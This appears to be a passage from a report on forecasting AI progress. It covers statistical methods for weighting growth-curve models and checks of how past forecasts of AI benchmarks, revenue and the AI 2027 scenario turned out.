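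If the forecaster had listed the rival model, in which capability has always doubled every 4 months, a weight of 1/9 would typically have made the odds against it about 28 to 1 instead of ten trillion to one. The model would have kept a probability of a little over 3%, enough to affect a plan that depends on fast growth.

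## Weighting models by how well they forecast

Tempering changes how strongly the data shift weight from one model to another, but each model's weight still depends on how close that model is to the truth on its own. A forecaster who only needs good probabilities can instead choose the weights that make the combined forecast score well. This doesn't require any model to be true, or anyone to believe that one is.

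### Stacking and model averaging

Both methods mix the models' predictive distributions, with weights $w_k$ that add up to 1. Model averaging uses each model's posterior probability as its weight. Stacking, in the form that Yao and colleagues recommend, uses the weights that maximise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_k w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k),$$

where $y_{-i}$ is the record without observation $i$. Each model predicts every observation from all the others, and the forecaster looks for the mixture of these predictions with the highest average log score. Model averaging rewards a model only for its own score. Under stacking, a model with a mediocre score can still earn weight if it does well on the observations that the other models miss.

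Yao and colleagues illustrate the difference with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidates have the same standard deviation, but their means are the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Under model averaging, the log odds of the mean-3 model over the mean-4 model grow by 0.1 per observation on average. After 200 observations that average 3.4, the odds are almost 500 million to one. With plenty of data, stacking instead puts about 62% of the weight on the mean-3 model and 38% on the mean-4 model. The average log score of this mixture is 0.011 below that of the true distribution, compared with 0.08 for the mean-3 model alone.

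The mixture still doesn't match the true distribution. Its standard deviation is 1.11, because mixing two bell curves gives a wider curve, not one centred between them. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) repeats the general point that a weighted sum of distributions can't reproduce every possible true distribution. For growth curves, the problem gets worse the further ahead the forecast looks, since a slow and a fast curve give similar forecasts for next month but very different ones for 2031.

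Stacking is also less affected by near-duplicate models. Suppose 15 observations average 3.4. Model averaging gives the mean-4 model a probability of 18%, but if the forecaster adds four more copies of it, the five copies together get 53%. Stacking's forecast stays the same, because the copies add no new mixtures. Similarly, if a forecaster lists five slightly different superexponential curves and one straight line, model averaging gives the superexponential curves too much weight unless the prior allows for the overlap.

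Model averaging can do worse than other methods even when the true model is among the candidates. In a regression with 15 candidates, one of them true, Yao and colleagues found that nearly every other method recovered the true model in large samples. Model averaging didn't, because the vague priors on the parameters distorted the marginal likelihoods. Stacking depends much less on those priors, since each model is fitted to the rest of the data before it predicts the held-out part.

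Weighting models by their leave-one-out scores is less reliable with small samples. Yao and colleagues found that these scores poorly predicted performance on new data when a model had fewer than about five observations per parameter. A curve with four parameters would therefore need data on about 20 AI systems, and more if the systems' errors are correlated.

### Tests that hold out the future

Leave-one-out scores have another problem when the data form a trend. The model predicts a system from 2024 using systems from 2023 and 2025, so the score measures how well it fills gaps. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, call such scores overly optimistic for forecasting, because later observations help predict earlier ones.

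The size of the problem depends on how strongly neighbouring observations are correlated. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) simulates a series in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 1. Estimating a single missing value from the values on either side of it gives a typical error of about 0.74. A forecast ten steps ahead has a typical error of about 2.15, even if the forecaster knows exactly how the series is generated.

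Bürkner and colleagues replace the leave-one-out score with

$$\sum_{i=L}^{N-M}\log p(y_{i+1},\dots,y_{i+M}\mid y_1,\dots,y_i).$$

The forecaster starts with a minimum of $L$ observations, predicts the next $M$, then adds one observation and repeats the process until the record of $N$ observations runs out. Stacking can use the scores from these predictions in place of leave-one-out scores.

The change can reverse a verdict. In the earlier seven-year example, the doubling time is 7 months for five years and 4 months for the last two. Suppose one forecaster extends a straight line through all the data so far, and another starts from the current level and assumes a doubling time of 4 months. These are the errors of their one-year forecasts, ignoring scatter:

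| Forecast made in month | For month | Fitted line (doublings) | 4-month pace (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 36 | 0 | 1.3 too high |
| 36 | 48 | 0 | 1.3 too high |
| 48 | 60 | 0 | 1.3 too high |
| 60 | 72 | 1.3 too low | 0 |
| 72 | 84 | 2.1 too low | 0 |

The root-mean-square error is 1.1 doublings for the line and 1.0 for the 4-month pace, so the two are nearly tied. In that example, the posterior odds against a permanent 4-month pace were ten trillion to one. A near tie is a much better summary for forecasting year eight, although it still gives the three tests from the old regime as much influence as the two from the new one. The comparison also relies on hindsight, since a forecaster in year two would have had little reason to consider a 4-month pace.

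A short record allows few tests of this kind. With 27 releases, one every two months, and a minimum of 10 before the first forecast, there are 12 tests that look a year ahead, but they overlap so much that at most two cover separate periods. Three-year forecasts can't be tested at all, because they need 18 future releases and only 17 remain after the first 10. Bürkner and colleagues tried their method on simulated series of 200 observations. Most of their paper is about saving computation by not refitting the model for each test, but that saving hardly matters with 27 releases.

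### A guarantee that needs no true model

Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem, called prediction with expert advice, that makes no assumptions about where the data come from. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) uses "expert" for any source of predictions, so a growth curve qualifies. In each round, the forecaster sees the experts' probabilities, announces a forecast and then learns the outcome. The forecaster's regret is their total loss minus that of a benchmark, such as the expert that turns out to be best.

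A Bayesian mixture has a small regret on any data whatsoever. Let $P_k(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ be the product of the probabilities that expert $k$ gave to the outcomes as they arrived. Its logarithm is the expert's total log score. If the forecaster starts with weights $w_k$ and updates them by Bayes' rule, the forecaster's own probabilities multiply to

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_k w_k\,P_k(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\ge\;w_k\,P_k(x_1,\dots,x_n)\quad\text{for every }k,$$

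because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log P\;\ge\;\log P_k-\log\frac1{w_k}.$$

With $N$ experts and equal starting weights, the forecaster's total log score is at most $\ln N$ below the best expert's. For four growth curves, this limit is 1.39, whether the record has 27 outcomes or 27,000.

The proof uses only arithmetic, so it holds even if releases share errors, the pace changes and every curve is false. This gives a forecaster a reason to use Bayes' rule without believing that one of the curves is true. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2008) calls it tenuous to read such weights as beliefs about a "true" expert, because experts normally predict the data and don't generate them.

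But the guarantee only compares the mixture with the candidates on the list. If every curve gives a sudden 20-point jump in the ECI a probability of at most one in a million, the mixture does too, and its log loss is at least 13.8 if the jump happens. A forecaster can protect against this by adding a curve or a wider distribution of scatter. Going from four candidates to eight raises the limit on the mixture's extra loss by only 0.69.

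Koolen and de Rooij add that the Bayesian mixture never beats the best expert's total score, so it can fail to use what the other experts know. Suppose a coin lands heads exactly 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and two experts give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The Bayesian mixture ends with the same total log score as each expert, while a fixed half-and-half mixture scores about 20 points higher. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) credits Vovk and Watkins (1998) with a method whose shortfall against the best fixed mixture grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. With two experts, averaging over all possible weights keeps the shortfall after $n$ rounds below $\ln(n+1)$, which is 6.9 for 1,000 tosses. For four curves and 27 releases, the corresponding limit is 8.3. That is more than the difference of about 6 between Moss's best and worst growth curves, so the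 guarantee is of little use on such a short record.

The $\ln N$ limit applies when each forecast is of the next outcome and the weights are updated after each outcome. Suppose a forecaster starts with equal weights on four curves and makes a five-year forecast every year. The forecaster makes five forecasts before learning the first result, and each can lose up to 1.39 relative to the best curve, for a total of up to 6.9. Updating the weights on short-range scores in the meantime could increase the loss. If the curve that is best five years out has fallen to a weight of 1% because it was slightly off on individual releases, a single long-range forecast can lose 4.6 relative to that curve.

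### When the best model changes

A mixture can have small regret over the whole record and still forecast badly for a long stretch. Suppose a steady curve scores 1 point higher than an accelerating curve on each of 12 releases, and then 1 point lower on each release after that. Under Bayes' rule, the odds take another 12 releases to return to even. At one release every two months, the mixture gives more weight to the curve that now forecasts worse for two years.

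Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's fixed-share algorithm, from 1998, shortens this delay. After each ordinary update, which produces weights $\hat w_{t,k}$, the forecaster takes a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the total and divides it equally among the experts:

$$w_{t+1,k}=(1-\alpha)\,\hat w_{t,k}+\frac{\alpha}{N}.$$

No expert's weight can then fall below $\alpha/N$ at the start of a round. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the accelerating curve still has a weight of about 4% when the change comes, and its weight overtakes the steady curve's after three releases instead of twelve.

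With four curves, 27 releases and $\alpha$ at 5%, this version also guarantees that the forecaster's total loss is at most 6.7 higher than that of someone who knew in advance which curve to start with, when to switch and which curve to switch to. Most of the 6.7 comes from not knowing when to switch or to which curve. If the best curve never changes, the limit relative to it is 2.4 instead of 1.39.

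Koolen and de Rooij show that fixed share is itself Bayesian updating, with a prior over sequences of experts. Under this prior, the forecaster has a 5% chance of picking an expert afresh at every release. Taken literally, the prior also limits confidence about the distant future. If one of two curves has a weight of 96% now, its weight for a release 30 steps (five years) ahead is only 60%. That may be more realistic for AI progress, though the figure comes almost entirely from the choice of $\alpha$. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) describes a related method, Mixing Past Posteriors, which works especially well when only a few experts from a long list are useful.

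Fixed share can only switch to a curve that is already on the list. It would have moved Cotra towards the faster of her trends sooner, but it could not have added the even faster one she hadn't considered.

### Rewarding the accuracy that matters

The log score treats every part of a forecast alike, while a planner may care about one part of it. Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, review a way to build this preference into the update. Ruben Loaiza-Maya and colleagues proposed it in 2021. The forecaster replaces the log likelihood with a score of past forecasts:

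$$\pi(\theta\mid y)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\,\exp\!\left[\eta\sum_{t}S\big(p(\cdot\mid\theta,y_{1:t}),\,y_{t+1}\big)\right].$$

Here $S$ is any score that rewards honest probabilities. It compares the forecast based on $\theta$ and the first $t$ observations with what came next. The constant $\eta$ sets the weight on the data. With the log score, the formula is Bayes' rule when $\eta$ is 1 and gives the tempered posterior for other values. Because $\theta$ can include mixture weights, the same formula can combine several growth curves.

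Suppose that nine in ten AI systems land around a known trend with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the tenth comes from a distribution with a standard deviation of 4. A forecaster models all the scatter with a single normal distribution. The log score is best at a standard deviation of 1.6, which puts the level that one system in 100 exceeds at 3.7 points above the trend, when the true figure is 5.1. A score based on accuracy about that level would select a standard deviation of 2.2. The resulting forecast would get the one-in-100 level right but overstate the ordinary scatter, which is a good trade-off for someone planning for surprises.

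Martin and colleagues report that, when the model is wrong, forecasts weighted this way often beat ordinary Bayesian ones on the chosen score, both in theory and in numerical tests. For AI progress, the difficulty is again too little data. About three in four records of 27 systems contain no system above the level that only one in 100 exceeds, so there is hardly anything to score forecasts of rare jumps against. The method is more useful for questions that come up often, such as how far above the trend the next release will be.

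### Why equal weights are hard to beat

All of these methods estimate weights from past performance, which in economics often doesn't improve forecasts. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* describes a 2004 comparison by James Stock and Mark Watson, in which the best combinations of forecasts were often those that adapted little or not at all to the data. Stock and Watson called this the forecast combination puzzle. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, finds that a simple average often outperforms more complicated weights in both real data and simulations.

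Estimation error explains much of the puzzle. In the example with a true mean of 3.4, a forecaster who gives equal weights to the mean-3 and mean-4 models loses only 0.005 in average log score compared with the best possible weights. A forecaster who estimates the two weights from 15 observations typically misses them by about 0.3 and loses about 0.03. Estimated weights become the better choice only after roughly 100 observations. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) mentions structural breaks as another suspected cause, because weights estimated before a break may not suit the data after it. Forecasters of AI progress face both estimation error and structural breaks.

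*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that standard tests of forecast accuracy can't detect a difference between estimated and equal weights when both combine the same models, because uncertainty about the models is much larger than the effect of the weights. So even if stacking shows no significant advantage on AI data, the best weights may still be unequal.

A weakness of equal weights is that they depend entirely on which models are on the list. Giving equal weights to all eight models in the example produces a loss of about 0.7 relative to the true distribution, compared with 0.08 for the mean-3 model alone. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives conditions under which equal weights are best for a broad class of scores. One condition is that all the forecasts perform equally well on average, which the paper describes as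 a plausible default when the forecaster is uncertain about their relative performance. If they do perform equally well, the best weights maximise disagreement among the forecasts. With three nearly identical superexponentials and one straight line, the line then gets about half the weight instead of the quarter it would get under equal weights.

Fixed equal weights can also lose up to $\ln N$ to the best model on every forecast, whereas the Bayesian mixture can lose at most $\ln N$ in total. The Bayesian weights are therefore safer for a long series of short-range forecasts in which one curve is clearly bad. For forecasts several years ahead, where the curves can't be tested against the record, roughly equal weights on a few distinct and plausible curves are a reasonable starting point.

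### Intervals from past forecast errors

Even a good mixture of models can give too narrow a range of forecasts if each model's range is too narrow. One remedy is to measure how far similar forecasts have missed in the past, rather than rely on the models' own error estimates. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of technologies including transistors, solar panels, chemicals, beer and DNA sequencing. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

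Their model is a random walk with drift:

$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\mu+n_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the logarithm of the cost in year $t$, $\mu$ the average yearly change and $n_t$ a random shock. In a straight-line model with independent scatter, a good year leaves no trace on the next one. Here a shock permanently moves the level from which later progress starts. The forecast for $\tau$ years ahead is the latest value plus $\tau$ times the average change over the last $m$ years. Let $r$ be the forecast error divided by the estimated standard deviation of the yearly shocks. If the shocks are independent and normal, the expected value of $r^2$ is

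$$E[r^2]=\Big(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\Big)\times\frac{m-1}{m-3}.$$

The term $\tau$ comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The term $\tau^2/m$ comes from error in the estimated drift, and is the larger of the two when the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover. The last fraction allows for uncertainty about the size of the shocks.

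Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from every possible starting year, using only the previous five yearly changes, and comparing them with what followed. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with forecast distance at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied. Farmer and Lafond traced this to shocks that carry over from one year to the next. Adding this carry-over, with a strength of 0.63, made the model match the errors across almost the whole range of distances. They chose that value to fit the errors, and the average of the estimates for individual technologies was only 0.25. The match is still some evidence for the model, because adjusting one number doesn't guarantee a good fit at 20 different distances.

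The results give some support to extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, although costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast over long horizons. Forecasts also improved with more years of past data, up to 16, the most that could be tested on a reasonable number of technologies. Older data were therefore worth keeping for these technologies, despite occasional breaks in the trend. This is a reason not to assume that the latest pace of AI progress is always the best guide, although a single field can still break from its past trend.

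Farmer and Lafond's results may look better than they should because they chose technologies that had improved over the full record. A forecaster in the middle of that record couldn't have known which technologies those would be. They left out nuclear electricity, for example, whose cost rose. However, they report that their basic results did not depend on which data they included.

For AI, the formula gives much wider intervals than a straight-line fit. Suppose five yearly ECI gains average 14 points, with a standard deviation of 4. Both methods then forecast a rise of around 70 points over the next five years. The formula gives a typical error of 18 points for that forecast, or about 25 if the squared errors double as they did for the 53 technologies. A straight line with independent scatter that produced equally variable gains would give an error of about 8.

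Borrowing the error sizes from other technologies requires caution. Farmer and Lafond found that faster improvement came with larger shocks, and their fitted line has

$$K\approx0.02+0.76\times(\text{yearly rate of improvement in logarithms}).$$

A horizon that doubles every 196 days improves at a rate of 1.29 a year in log terms, which would imply yearly shocks of about a factor of 2.7 in either direction. But the fastest technology in the data, DNA sequencing, improved at 0.84, and all of the data measure costs or prices, not performance on tests. AI forecasters can't yet build a comparable set of forecast errors from their own field, because the few capability series are short and overlap.

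Mixing more extrapolations would not necessarily narrow the intervals. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up study, compared forecasts from a steady yearly trend with forecasts from Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production grows. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so averaging them would have cancelled little of the error. A forecaster who fits one AI curve against time and another against computing power may have the same problem, because anything unusual about the recent record affects both fits.

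## How forecasts of AI capability have turned out

Farmer and Lafond could check thousands of old forecasts of technology costs. The record for AI is far shorter, but a fair number of forecasts made since 2024 can now be checked. A forecast can miss because the curve had the wrong shape, the forecaster chose the wrong curve from several, or the interval around a sensible curve was too narrow. Most published checks compare only the central forecast with the outcome, so they can't show whether the stated uncertainty was right.

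### Backtests of benchmark curves

Early work tried to predict benchmark scores from the computing power used to train a model. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), a 2024 paper by David Owen found that training compute predicts average performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, but not performance on single tasks. Ho and colleagues note that Owen also found forecasting especially hard before scores reach the steep part of their S-curve. Until then, every system scores close to zero, and it is hard to tell from the data when scores will start to climb.

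Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to forecast benchmark scores. Two fit an S-curve that predicts the score directly from either release date or training compute. The other four first fit a straight line that predicts a general measure of capability from date or compute, and then an S-curve that predicts the score from that measure. The measure was either the Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two systems' answers, or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for most of the variation between models.

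For the backtest, they sorted 38 language models by release date into four groups. They fitted each route to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. Only models at the frontier counted towards the error, which is the typical miss in percentage points across six benchmarks:

| Route to the score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
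|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts that used release date to predict PC-1, and PC-1 to predict scores, did best. Forecasts that used Elo did badly only when they started from compute, with an error of 19.7 points. In a separate test that gave the S-curve each model's actual Elo rating, it predicted scores to within 8.0 points, so most of the 19.7-point error probably came from the line relating compute to Elo.

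This small backtest compares curves with one another. Some test periods lasted only two months, and each included few frontier models, so the gap between 8.2 and 9.5 means little. For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best approach, from date through Elo, because nearly every leading system has a public Elo rating.

They published forecasts for January 2026 on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems, Cybench of tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench of machine-learning research problems on which 1 is the level of human experts. Epoch AI later compiled the best scores at the end of 2025:

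| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Best score at the end of 2025 | Actual progress against the forecast curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% | about 3 months late |
| Cybench | 66% | 82% | about 6 months early |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | well over a year early |

The last column gives the date on which each forecast curve would have reached the actual score. Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when scores would reach 90% on the first two benchmarks (March and December 2026, respectively) and 1 on RE-Bench (about December 2026). These dates give each forecast a second point, and two points roughly fix an S-curve with a known ceiling.

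The first two forecasts assume the best agent software then available, meaning the tools and prompts that turn a language model into an agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple agent and 62% with the best public one. The RE-Bench forecast was based on tests in which METR had made little effort to get the most out of each system, so part of its error reflects better agents rather than a faster trend.

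The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench missed in opposite directions, although both used the same line from date to Elo. A wrong pace for general progress can't explain both errors, so at least one must come from the step between Elo and the benchmark score, which depends on the ceiling and the agent software. The misses of 6 and 16 points are on average not much larger than the backtest's 9.5, even though the forecasts were made nearly a year ahead and the backtests often covered only a few months.

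Pimpale and colleagues gave 95% intervals for their dates, and results so far have been consistent with them. Scores on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench were both below 90% at the end of 2025, which the intervals allowed. On RE-Bench, the interval for reaching a score of 1 ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro passed 1 by the end of 2025, about a year before the central date but apparently inside the interval. That interval was nearly eight years wide, so it was likely to contain the date but would have been of little use to a planner.

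### A trend that reasoning models broke

Ho and colleagues backtested a straight-line forecast on the common capability scale they developed, which underlies the ECI. They fitted the line to frontier systems released up to about September 2024 and extended it over the following year. They chose that cutoff because it fell just before reasoning models arrived, which made the test as hard as possible. The forecast was slightly too low. Every system that set a record after the cutoff was a reasoning model, and Ho and colleagues think the spread of reasoning probably caused the error.

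The forecast error looks larger or smaller depending on where the trend line starts. On their scale, the frontier rose from 1.81 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 2.65 with GPT-5 in August 2025, a gain of 0.84. Their later two-part fit estimates that the frontier rose by 0.352 a year before April 2024. A forecaster who started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and assumed that pace would have expected a gain of about 0.41, about half the actual gain.

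They also tested whether a forecaster could notice such a change while it was happening. In simulated data with moderate noise, their method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations in which the pace never changed, and in up to 54% under the worst conditions. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, an alarm would multiply the odds of a doubling by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. A forecaster who started at 4 to 1 against a doubling would then give it a probability of about 40%. The method found a speed-up of 1.95 times in the historical record, just under the threshold of 2 for an alarm.

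Epoch AI's more recent trend line, fitted only to reasoning models, does give a range for the end of 2026, and the November 2026 record falls within it. The forecast covers only a few months, so it hardly tests the trend.

### The AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 respondents. They were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress, with half thinking machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Respondents could base their forecasts on anything, so the survey tests their judgement, including which trends they chose to rely on, rather than the accuracy of any particular curve.

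| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |

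The levels include the scores of OpenAI's o3, which was announced while the survey was open. On RE-Bench and FrontierMath, the median forecast was almost exactly right. On Cybench, respondents expected a gain of 27 points, but the actual gain was 47. Based on the few dozen respondents who gave reasons, Epoch AI thinks some didn't extrapolate the existing trend and others expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores in hacking.

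The accuracy of the overall median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was partly luck. It fell between the forecasts of two groups with different information, each of which was less accurate than the combined median. The median forecast made before o3 was about 30% below the eventual outcome. Respondents who forecast after o3 had just seen a jump from 2% to 24% and overreacted slightly, with a median about 10% above the outcome.

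The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was already out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the real total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion. Tripling the corrected starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains part of the error, and a growth rate well outside recent experience explains the rest.

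The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. Those probabilities have an average log score of −0.72, slightly worse than the −0.69 from answering 50% each time. Three decisions by one company are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but the forecasters did noticeably better on benchmarks than on these questions.

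### Whether the survey's intervals were wide enough

The survey is unusual in scoring intervals as well as medians. On the five benchmarks, where outcomes were close to what respondents expected, about 81% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome, so respondents were well calibrated. They were clearly overconfident about revenue, the one question where growth left its usual range, with only 58% of intervals containing the outcome.

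The 81% coverage is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks, because the 684 intervals cover only five outcomes. Every respondent's interval for Cybench, for example, was checked against the same score. If all respondents had given identical, perfectly calibrated 80% intervals, coverage on each question would be either 100% or 0%, and the average over five independent questions would typically miss 80% by about 18 points. Real respondents disagreed, which makes coverage on each question less extreme, but part of that effect comes from the disagreement itself rather than from any individual's good calibration.

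Intervals were also optional. On RE-Bench, only 149 of 380 respondents gave a valid one, and they may think more carefully about uncertainty than the rest. The OSWorld figure may also need revising, because Epoch AI raised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

### Forecasts graded on faulty tests

Forecasts of SWE-bench Verified scores were too high regardless of who made them. This puzzled Epoch AI, which thought only 5–10% of the problems were faulty, because different systems had together solved 87%. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a system that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score roughly 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of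 the problems in training, which may explain how systems together solved more than 84%.

If the real ceiling was about 84%, forecasts of 87% and 88% were higher than a flawless programmer would reliably have scored. The forecasters then misjudged the ceiling, though their views about the pace of progress may have been reasonable. An S-curve with a fixed ceiling of 100%, like the one Pimpale and colleagues used, also sets the ceiling too high.

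Because of faults in FrontierMath, someone who judged AI's mathematical ability well but trusted the benchmark could have looked much too optimistic. The forecaster who wrote Epoch AI's analysis had expected a 2025 score clearly above 50% and thought 75% not unreasonable. The result was 40.7%, and he afterwards listed the mistakes that had led him to his forecast. If Epoch AI's correction for the benchmark's first version, described earlier, also applies to this result, the score becomes about 71%, which is close to 75%.

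OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, so the outcome came from a different test than the one respondents had seen. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Some respondents also forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, Epoch AI's estimate of the highest possible average, apparently without considering that there was a maximum.

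### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with events through the end of 2025. For each of 15 numerical predictions, it estimates the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. It then averages these estimates within categories such as revenue and computing power, and combines the categories. Depending on the method, the result was between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace, and the project settled on roughly 65%.

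Averaging over the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors prefer their lower figure of 65% because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule but isn't what they are most uncertain about. In the scenario, full automation of coding comes about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take 32 months and arrive in late 2027, while at 84% it would take 25 months and arrive in spring 2027.

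The categories differed widely:

- **Revenue.** OpenAI's yearly rate reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- **Valuation.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, a level the scenario's leading company reached in June.
- **Programming.** The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The faulty problems can't account for this gap, since 74.5% is well below 84%.
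- **Time horizons.** The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

For time horizons, 0.66 is the fairer score for the forecast that readers saw. The 1.04 figure is relevant to whether the model behind the forecast is worth using again. Someone who chose between the two figures after seeing the outcome could call the same forecast excellent or about 50% too fast.

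Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software, got the worst grade. According to Second Thoughts, it stood at only 17% of the predicted level. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflects benchmark scores and data centres. The AI Futures Project conceded in reply to a reader that the uplift grade was arguably too harsh. A METR trial published after AI 2027 had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025. The AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of what uplift had been when it wrote the scenario, and its estimate for late 2025 is now about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from overestimating uplift in April 2025, and is weaker evidence of how fast uplift grew afterwards.

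These grades test whether the scenario's path was about right, and for 2025 it was somewhat too fast. They don't test stated uncertainty, because a scenario is a single path. Progress at 65% of its pace could be consistent with the authors' probabilities or well outside them.

### Reversals during 2026

The 65% grade was soon out of date. The AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts later over 2025, but its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved them earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for when an AI could replace a company's software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In response to Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's path.

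The largest revision came after METR's report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combine METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before with its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Together these imply that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. By that measure, reality is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect an AI that outperforms human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of this happening before 2029.

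The 65% figure averages over many quantities across the industry, while the five-month figure concerns a single quantity at one company. METR says it would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone gives a speed-up of between 1.24 and 2.6 times. The low end would make the comparison with AI 2027 much less dramatic.

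Outsiders can't check the calculation. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and the company then redacted the most important evidence, calling it proprietary. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi says the shift towards earlier dates is in the right direction, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He also argues that forecasters already had the evidence to make many of these updates months before, and should have done so.

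A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, because an expected change is a reason to change now. The direction of revisions should therefore be unpredictable. A misspecified model can break this rule by repeatedly erring in the same direction, as in the earlier example of a model that assumes constant gains when gains are growing. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts towards earlier dates three times, in April, slightly in August and strongly in November. If each direction were equally likely, three revisions in a row would all go in the same direction about a quarter of the time, so this run alone is weak evidence that the forecasters reacted too slowly.

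The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) also raised its forecasts. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that panellists surveyed from 20 April to 11 May 2026 expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had expected about nine months earlier. The revision shows that events had exceeded their expectations. Nobody can score the forecasts themselves until 2040.

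### Whether forecasters usually underestimate

Many of the forecasts that missed were too low. Among the central forecasts, this was true of the curves for Cybench and RE-Bench, the capability line from 2024, the survey's revenue forecast, Cotra's January 2026 forecasts and the sigmoid that levelled off in 2025. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, but the ratio now seems to be about 20. The difference is a factor of 5, or 2.3 doublings, which is about nine months of progress if horizons double every four months.

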